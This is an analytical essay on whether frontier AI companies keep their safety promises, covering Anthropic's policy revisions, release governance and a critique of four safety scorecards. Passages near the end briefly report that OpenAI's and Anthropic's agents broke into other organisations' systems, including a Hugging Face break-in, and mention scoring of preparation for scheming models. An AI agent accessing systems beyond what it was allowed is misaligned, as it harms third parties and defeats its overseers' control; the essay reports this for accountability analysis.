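These changes are hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments. According to Freshfields' summary, the signatories agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds. The summary mentions no exception for competitors. In July 2026, Anthropic still listed the Seoul commitments among those it was meeting or working towards. It may have a firmer rule in its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document it uses to comply with SB 53 and other laws. The RSP remains voluntary, so breaching it wouldn't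 automatically break the law.

### The ledger in December 2026

| Promise | Deadline | Escape clause | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023: 20% of the computing power it had secured for work on superintelligence | July 2027 | None, but no agreed way to count | Not yet due; OpenAI broadened its meaning in 2024 |
| Twenty companies, from 2024: publish a safety framework | February 2025 | None in the summary | Twelve published; Mistral and Z.ai still had no full framework in mid-2026 |
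| Google, 2023: publish reports on significant new models | None | Covers only "significant" models | Model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came about three weeks after release |
| Anthropic, 2023: apply ASL-3 protections when a model needs them | When a model might reach the threshold | Competitors' conduct | Kept in May 2025, with a later gap |
| Anthropic, 2025: sabotage reports on more capable models | None | Covers only "clearly" more capable models | Kept for Opus 4.6 |
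| OpenAI, 2026: publish a disclosure framework | "Within weeks" | None | Kept |
| Anthropic, 2023: pause if safeguards aren't ready | When a model might reach the threshold | Competitors' conduct, widened in 2024 | Withdrawn in February 2026 |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta: pause near danger thresholds | When a model approaches the threshold | Some depend on competitors | Weakened or dropped, according to the Future of Life Institute |

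OpenAI's promise to give outside assessors the access of an employee also belongs in the ledger, as partly kept.

### Changing a promise as it falls due

A company breaks a promise if it acts against the wording in force at the time. There is no public evidence that Anthropic broke its promise to pause, since no known model required a pause that the company refused to make. But a company can also avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it at the last moment, so a record of its promises should separate changes made well in advance from those made as the promise starts to constrain it.

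Anthropic says it rewrote the RSP before reaching the higher danger levels. That seems true of its commitment to pause, but less so of another commitment. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to argue in writing that it had reduced the risks from misaligned AI to an acceptable level if a model could do the work of a junior Anthropic researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold. By then, Anthropic had published a sabotage report on Opus 4.6, which covered some of what the written argument would have.

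The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and the company's update page reveal a pattern.

| What Anthropic loosened | Date | What was falling due |
|---|---|---|
| Time between full rounds of tests, from three months to six | October 2024 | It had finished its latest tests three days late |
| Promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | March 2025 | It adopted ASL-3 protections in May |
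| Types of malicious insider that ASL-3 security must stop | 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security took effect that month |
| Promise to pause, and the junior-researcher threshold | 24 February 2026 | It had said two weeks earlier that the threshold was hard to rule out |

An innocent explanation is that people discover a rule's faults when they are about to use it, because that is when they examine it most closely. Anthropic argued, for example, that the threats behind ASL-3 didn't justify protection against the most sophisticated insiders. But if the company were only correcting mistakes, we would expect some rules to become stricter as they fell due. Anthropic has tightened some rules, and it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews, for example, but none of the changes in the table made its safeguards or tests more demanding.

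To apply the distinction consistently, an assessor could count a change as late if, within six months of the change, the company missed the old requirement, became subject to it, or said it could no longer confidently rule out that the requirement applied. All four changes in the table would count as late. A company should have to explain the timing of a late change, though lateness doesn't prove bad faith.

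Some changes are easy to miss. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to "periodically release information on internal reports" of possible breaches of the policy. In version 3.4, it says only that it "may" give public notice of a confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. Anthropic calls version 3.0 a "comprehensive rewrite" in the log, but didn't mention this change in its announcement. The old promise was one of the few by any frontier AI company to publish something close to outcome figures.

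### Companies that promise little

DeepSeek didn't sign the Seoul commitments and has no published safety framework, so it has no promises of either kind to break. Anthropic has made dozens of promises and withdrawn an important one. A ranking based only on broken and withdrawn promises would put DeepSeek above Anthropic.

Percentages have the same problem. A company that makes 20 promises and keeps 16 gets 80%, while one that makes two easy promises and keeps both gets 100%. An assessor can avoid this by marking every company against the same list of promises, with "never made" as a possible outcome. On a list of 20, the first company has kept 16 and the second only two.

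The penalty for breaking a promise also affects how many promises companies make. Suppose a kept promise earns one point, a broken one costs *k* points, and one never made earns nothing. A company that cares about its score will make a promise only if its chance of keeping it is above:

*k* / (1 + *k*)

If the penalty *k* is 1, the company needs a chance above 50% of keeping a promise to gain from making it. If *k* is 4, it needs a chance above 80%, so it will probably make fewer and safer promises. A very low penalty would encourage promises that the company is unlikely to keep. A reasonable compromise is to give zero for a promise that the company withdraws openly and well in advance, a small penalty for a late change, and a larger one for a breach.

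### Who can stop a release

A company's promise to delay dangerous models depends on somebody having the power to enforce it. Outsiders can ask who decides whether to release a model, who can overrule that decision, and whether the public can read the rules.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can override it. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove the leaders' power to do this. The board's Safety and Security Committee is above the leaders, and OpenAI said in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

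At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide alone whether to go ahead. But if the case for doing so relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from competitors, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. The policy doesn't specify who judges whether the case relies heavily on that argument.

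The trust's main power is indirect. It can elect directors and, over time, a majority of the board, which could then replace the chief executive. But the board approves changes to the RSP, and the trust is only consulted on them. Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a large enough majority of its shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

Google DeepMind publishes a safety framework, but the institute could not tell which body, if any, can halt a release independently of the company's executives.

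| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who normally decides on a release? | Company leaders, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Unclear |
| Who can block it under the published rules? | A board committee | Board and trust, in one special case | No evidence |
| Can the public read the framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it leaves the authority to halt a release unclear |

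OpenAI's committee has the clearest written power, but it may find that power hard to use. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Kahn recounts that staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and several of the directors who had removed him left the board. Because of this, the committee may hesitate to delay a product that the chief executive and most employees want to release. The best evidence that it can use its power would be a case in which it delayed a release against the leaders' wishes and OpenAI said so publicly.

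### Criteria for promises and governance

The table applies five checkable criteria to Anthropic, which publishes more of the relevant history than most companies do.

| Test | Anthropic | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|
| For how many revisions of its framework did it publish a marked-up comparison? | Four of seven up to May 2026, but not version 3.0 | Mark up small revisions and call the large ones rewrites |
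| How many days' notice did it give before its latest major weakening took effect? | None: it announced version 3.0 the day it took effect | Give long notice of a vague change |
| Has it published a list of its own breaches? | Yes, four in October 2024 | List only trivial ones |
| Can a named body outside management block any release under the published rules? | No, only in a special case | Let the chief executive choose the body's members |
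| Has that body ever publicly blocked or delayed one? | No evidence | Stage a short delay to a minor product |

Anthropic has loosened its rule on giving notice of policy changes. Version 2.2 required the company to publish a new policy before any changes took effect, but version 3.4 allows it to publish on the day they take effect. Thirty days' notice would give staff and outsiders time to object while the old promise still applied.

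A public change log should list every promise the company added, removed or reworded, with the old and new text side by side and a reason for each change. The company might still leave out a change, so outsiders need their own copies of each version. METR keeps an archive of companies' safety frameworks, including every version of Anthropic's since 2023, so readers can find changes that a company's log doesn't mention.

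## Existing scorecards and their track records

Most people rely on scorecards rather than comparing old versions of safety frameworks or searching court records themselves. Scorecards reduce such evidence to a grade or percentage for each company. Four have covered the main frontier AI companies: AI Lab Watch, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, SaferAI's ratings and Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index.

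### AI Lab Watch

Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch in April 2024 with no funding and no organisation behind him. In May 2025 he replaced the scorecard with a new one made from scratch, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable. The table gives the weights and leading scores that AI Lab Watch (2025) listed that July.

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
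| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% |
| Preventing harm from models that scheme | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% |
| Sharing information about risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% |
| Weighted total | 100% | 27% | 21% | 17% |

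Meta got 5%, xAI and Microsoft 3%, and DeepSeek 1%.

Stein-Perlman called the scores and weights "largely judgment calls". If all seven categories counted equally, the top three companies would stay in the same order, with totals of 26%, 20% and 15%. But OpenAI would overtake Google DeepMind if sharing information about risks counted for more than about 23% of the total. A weight that high would be reasonable for a reader who mainly wants to know whether a company reports bad news.

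Stein-Perlman (2025) announced the new version in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, where he wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. When a commenter asked why it then had so many numbers, he replied that they were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute. Another reader asked what a score of 100% or 37% would mean, and nobody in the thread answered. Without an answer, Anthropic's 27%, the best score, could mean that even Anthropic was doing very little or that the scale was extremely demanding.

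The site's last update was on 15 September 2025. Stein-Perlman doesn't seem to have explained publicly why he stopped, but according to his forum profile he now researches donation opportunities. In the 2024 launch discussion, he predicted that someone else would soon fill the niche, and thought a version designed to attract attention would need a credible organisation and recognised experts. The Future of Life Institute published its first index later that year.

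### How the Future of Life Institute grades companies

The Future of Life Institute produces its grades in four steps:

1. Its staff collect evidence on 37 indicators, using company documents, news reports, test results and a 35-question survey of the companies.
2. Seven outside experts read the evidence and give each company a letter grade in the domains they know about. There are six domains, and each reviewer decides how much each indicator matters.
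3. The institute averages the reviewers' grades in each domain.
4. It averages the six domain scores to get the overall grade.

The domains count equally, even though the number of indicators in each ranges from four to ten. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing. If reviewers weighted those four equally, whistleblowing would account for 12.5% of the overall grade, though it makes up 8% of the indicators.

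The table shows the overall grades in all four editions, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A).

| Company | Late 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | D | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
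| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |

Some of the changes are too small to mean anything. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C because its score slipped by 0.03, and a C+ starts at 2.3. (The summer 2026 text still calls it a C+ in one place.) If five reviewers graded a domain, one of them switching from a B to a C would lower the overall score by:

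1 / (5 × 6) = 0.033

The institute had also added a reviewer and two indicators since the previous edition. xAI's fall of 0.52 is much harder to dismiss.

### The governance grades

The governance domain is the closest to safety culture. It includes the whistleblowing indicators and also covers whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit. The grades below come from the Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 edition and the two that followed.

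| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A- | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C- | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D | C- | C- |
| Meta | D- | D | D+ |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | D+ | D- |
| xAI | C- | D | F |
| Z.ai | D+ | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D+ | D | F |
| Mistral | – | – | F |

These grades don't closely follow the institute's own scores for whistleblowing policies. Anthropic's policy score nearly doubled between summer and winter 2025, but its governance grade fell from A- to B-. DeepSeek's policy score was 0 in all three editions, yet its governance grade fell from D+ to F. The 2026 reviewers disagreed about companies with no visible record. Some found "not much to evaluate", while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation there.

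The reviewers also found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba didn't match their written policies. They were most critical of Meta, for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. In Alibaba's case, they cited retaliation against someone who had reported a sexual assault, which has nothing to do with AI but is relevant to whether staff feel safe speaking up.

A grade can also rise while something readers care about gets worse. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic's safety framework a C+ in winter 2025. Anthropic then withdrew its promise to pause. Reviewers criticised the withdrawal, but the framework's grade rose to a B-, probably because they liked its detail and its provisions for outside review. Readers have to go to the comments to learn about the withdrawn promise.

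### SaferAI and Stanford

SaferAI, a non-profit, rates companies' published safety frameworks as plans for managing risk, so its ratings can't show whether companies follow them. It assesses whether a company looks for risks systematically, sets measurable limits, plans adequate safeguards, and makes somebody responsible and subjects them to independent oversight. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%, and rated none of them better than "weak". Anthropic and Google DeepMind had scored higher in the first round. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

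Stanford's *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* measures openness, and only part of it concerns safety. It has 100 questions: 34 about the resources that go into a model, 30 about the model and its release, and 36 about how people use it. A company gets a point for each adequate disclosure. IBM's record score of 95 is therefore weak evidence about its safety culture, and IBM had missed the Seoul deadline for a full safety framework.

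The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the drop overstates any decline in companies' openness. The 2025 edition explains that the researchers changed the indicators and made several of them harder to satisfy. They also added DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, which averaged 21.5. Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 49.

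Some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Meta's score fell by 29 points, OpenAI's by 14 and Anthropic's by 5, though these declines are probably due in part to the tougher questions.

### Do they rank companies alike?

Five companies appeared in all four scorecards in 2025. The table shows how each scorecard ranked them against one another. Stanford scored Google as a whole, while the others scored Google DeepMind.

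| Company | AI Lab Watch | Future of Life Institute, summer | SaferAI | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Meta | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| xAI | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The scorecards' rankings match at the top and nearly match at the bottom, but Google DeepMind ranks anywhere from second to fourth. The scores vary far more than the rankings. Anthropic got 27% from AI Lab Watch and 35% from SaferAI, but 82% in an earlier assessment, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI Safety Policies*, which compared companies' policies with practices the British government had asked about. Percentages are therefore useful only for comparing companies on the same scorecard.

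The agreement among the four scorecards is also weaker evidence than four independent verdicts would be. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence in its 2026 section on safety frameworks, and AI Lab Watch's list of safety research in another section. All four scorecards rely heavily on what companies publish, so a company that writes thorough documents will probably do well on all of them.

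Each scorecard relies on judgement in a different place. At AI Lab Watch, one person chose both the scores and the weights. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers each apply their own weights, which readers can't see. SaferAI judges how good a framework is. Stanford's questions are the narrowest and the closest to checkable criteria, but the team still has to decide what counts as an adequate answer.

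*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from Stanford, lists only two indicators on which OpenAI disclosed enough and Anthropic did not, which are rewards for people who find flaws and data retention. Whistleblower protection is not one of them, so the Stanford team must have either denied OpenAI that point or given it to Anthropic as well. Yet OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, and Anthropic published one only in December 2025, after the team had settled the scores.

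### Bad news and dissent

None of the four directly scores whether a company publishes negative safety results.

| Scorecard | Closest measure of reporting bad news | Closest measure of how the company treats dissent |
|---|---|---|
| AI Lab Watch | Sharing information on incidents, risks and capabilities, worth 8% | None in the seven categories, though the site separately lists "integrity incidents" |
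| Future of Life Institute | Reporting serious incidents to governments and other companies | Three indicators on whistleblowing, including the company's record |
| SaferAI | Disclosure of incidents, as part of risk governance | Whether the company establishes a safety-oriented culture |
| Stanford | Disclosure of security incidents and of misuse, two points out of 100 | Whether the company discloses a whistleblower protection policy |

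Stanford also asks whether a company tested its model for risks and published the results by the time of release. A company that publishes twenty flattering results could get the same point as one that publishes its failures. But Stanford's is the only one of the four scorecards that covers how a company divides computing power between its teams, which could reveal how much goes to safety.

An indicator that the Future of Life Institute added in 2026 could even discourage companies from disclosing problems. It covers publicly reported incidents in which a company's products caused or could have caused serious harm, and how the company responded. A company that reports its own incident adds to its record. Reviewers can give credit for a good response, but they can't penalise an incident that a company has successfully hidden.

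### Did companies change after being scored?

The best evidence of influence comes from Stanford's 2024 edition. The researchers asked companies to submit reports and compared them with what was already public. On average, the companies disclosed new information on 16.6 of the 100 indicators, and some set up internal processes for doing so. Without the request, they probably would not have released most of this information that spring.

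The effect didn't last. Stanford CRFM reports that 74% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit reports in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025. Anthropic and Mistral were among those that stopped. Stanford's index may have had more lasting influence through lawmakers, since its researchers say it contributed to the transparency rules in the EU's AI Act.

Participation in the Future of Life Institute's survey has been steadier. Five of eight companies answered in winter 2025 (Kulp, 2025, *It's 'kind of jarring'*), and five of nine did in summer 2026, when Meta joined but xAI dropped out. Answering can directly raise a company's score, because one indicator is whether it completed the survey, and its answers can earn credit elsewhere. xAI's score nearly halved in the edition it didn't answer for. But reviewers also criticised xAI over reports that its Grok model had produced sexual images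 of minors, so the lack of a survey response can't explain the whole fall.

It is harder to say whether the index persuaded companies to publish policies. Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy and OpenAI expanded its own after poor marks from the institute, but AIWI's campaign and California's new law may have mattered more. Five companies have published or updated safety frameworks, but the institute notes that legal deadlines in the United States and Europe were approaching.

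A clearer test would be whether companies accept recommendations that no law requires. In July 2026 the institute urged OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding its Safety Advisory Group, and urged Anthropic to restore its promise to pause. Neither seems to have done so by early December.

### Did the grades anticipate trouble?

The July 2026 index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, and two reviewers singled it out for testing for a wide range of risks. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced the break-in that OpenAI's agents turned out to have carried out.

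The ranking was a weaker endorsement than it sounds, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all got a C+ for risk assessment, and OpenAI's grade had fallen from a B in winter 2025. The risk assessment domain covers how a company tests its models and who checks the tests, but not whether the company can keep a model contained during testing.

The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, but a later date might not have helped, because an index based on public information can't include warnings that a company keeps private. By then OpenAI had seen related behaviour from its agents and knew about the wiki incident, and it had disclosed neither.

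The reviewers' comments were more useful than the grade. The Future of Life Institute noted that OpenAI had completed external testing only "after some period of broad internal use", and recommended that the company assess the risks of internal use first. This comment identified a period in which a powerful model could cause trouble before outsiders had finished testing it, though it didn't predict a break-in.

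One incident is weak evidence against the index. Suppose that, if the grades are informative, a top-rated company has a 10% chance of a serious incident in a given year, and that if they are worthless the chance is 15%. A reader who started out 50% confident that the grades were informative should still be 40% confident after an incident at a top-rated company:

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.15) = 0.40

The incident does rule out treating first place as a guarantee. It can't establish whether companies with better grades have fewer failures in general.

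Counting incidents across companies would be misleading too. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two highest-rated companies, have both admitted that their models broke into other organisations' systems. DeepSeek and Mistral, which got Fs, don't seem to have reported anything similar, so a simple count would make the higher-rated companies look more dangerous.

AI Lab Watch had the opposite problem. In July 2025 it scored all seven companies between 2% and 8% on preparation for models that scheme, including models used internally. Given what happened a year later, that looks like a sensible warning about the industry, but it didn't help predict which company would have trouble first.

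A fairer test would use conduct that outsiders can compare across companies, such as whether a company discloses an incident before someone else does. The July 2026 index gave Anthropic a B+ for information sharing and OpenAI a B-. That summer, Anthropic published its break-ins within a week of finding them, while OpenAI said nothing about the wiki until outsiders published their findings. Anthropic also had the better governance grade three months before OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Both results fit the grades, but random guesses would get both right a quarter of the time. A convincing test would need many more cases, chosen before anyone knew the outcomes.

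### Who does the grading

The Future of Life Institute admits that its focus on documented practices "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture". It also can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are true. A company with a poor safety culture could therefore get a better grade than it deserves if its reports are well written.

Critics also question whether the institute is independent enough to grade companies, since it campaigns for strong action on catastrophic risk. Two of the ten information-sharing indicators partly support this criticism. One rewards companies for answering the institute's survey. The other rewards them for endorsing an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. A company could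 be careful about safety and still disagree with such a ban.

The effect of these two indicators is limited. If reviewers weighted all ten equally, the two together could change an overall score by at most:

0.2 × 4 / 6 = 0.13

That is about a third of the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI in July 2026, but more than four times the fall that lowered OpenAI's grade from a C+.

Some of the index's reviewers have strong public views. In comments published by the Future of Life Institute, David Krueger of the University of Montreal called companies' lack of progress on credible safety plans "scandalous". Stuart Russell backed AIWI's campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, and the index grades companies partly on whether they have done so.

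The institute replies that it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and left the scoring to them. Having opinions on AI risk is not a conflict of interest in the usual sense, and people with no opinions on the subject would probably not know much about it. The institute also publishes the evidence its reviewers saw, so sceptics can grade the companies themselves. But it keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers agreed or one harsh reviewer lowered a company's grade. It could solve much of this problem by publishing the range of grades in each domain without naming the reviewers.

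Academic scorecards have conflicts of interest too. Kevin Klyman, who co-led Stanford's 2025 index, took a job at Google that October. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* discloses this and says the team had already settled every score, Klyman did no further work on the project, and a colleague reviewed his contributions. Readers can judge the conflict for themselves because the team reported the dates and its precautions.
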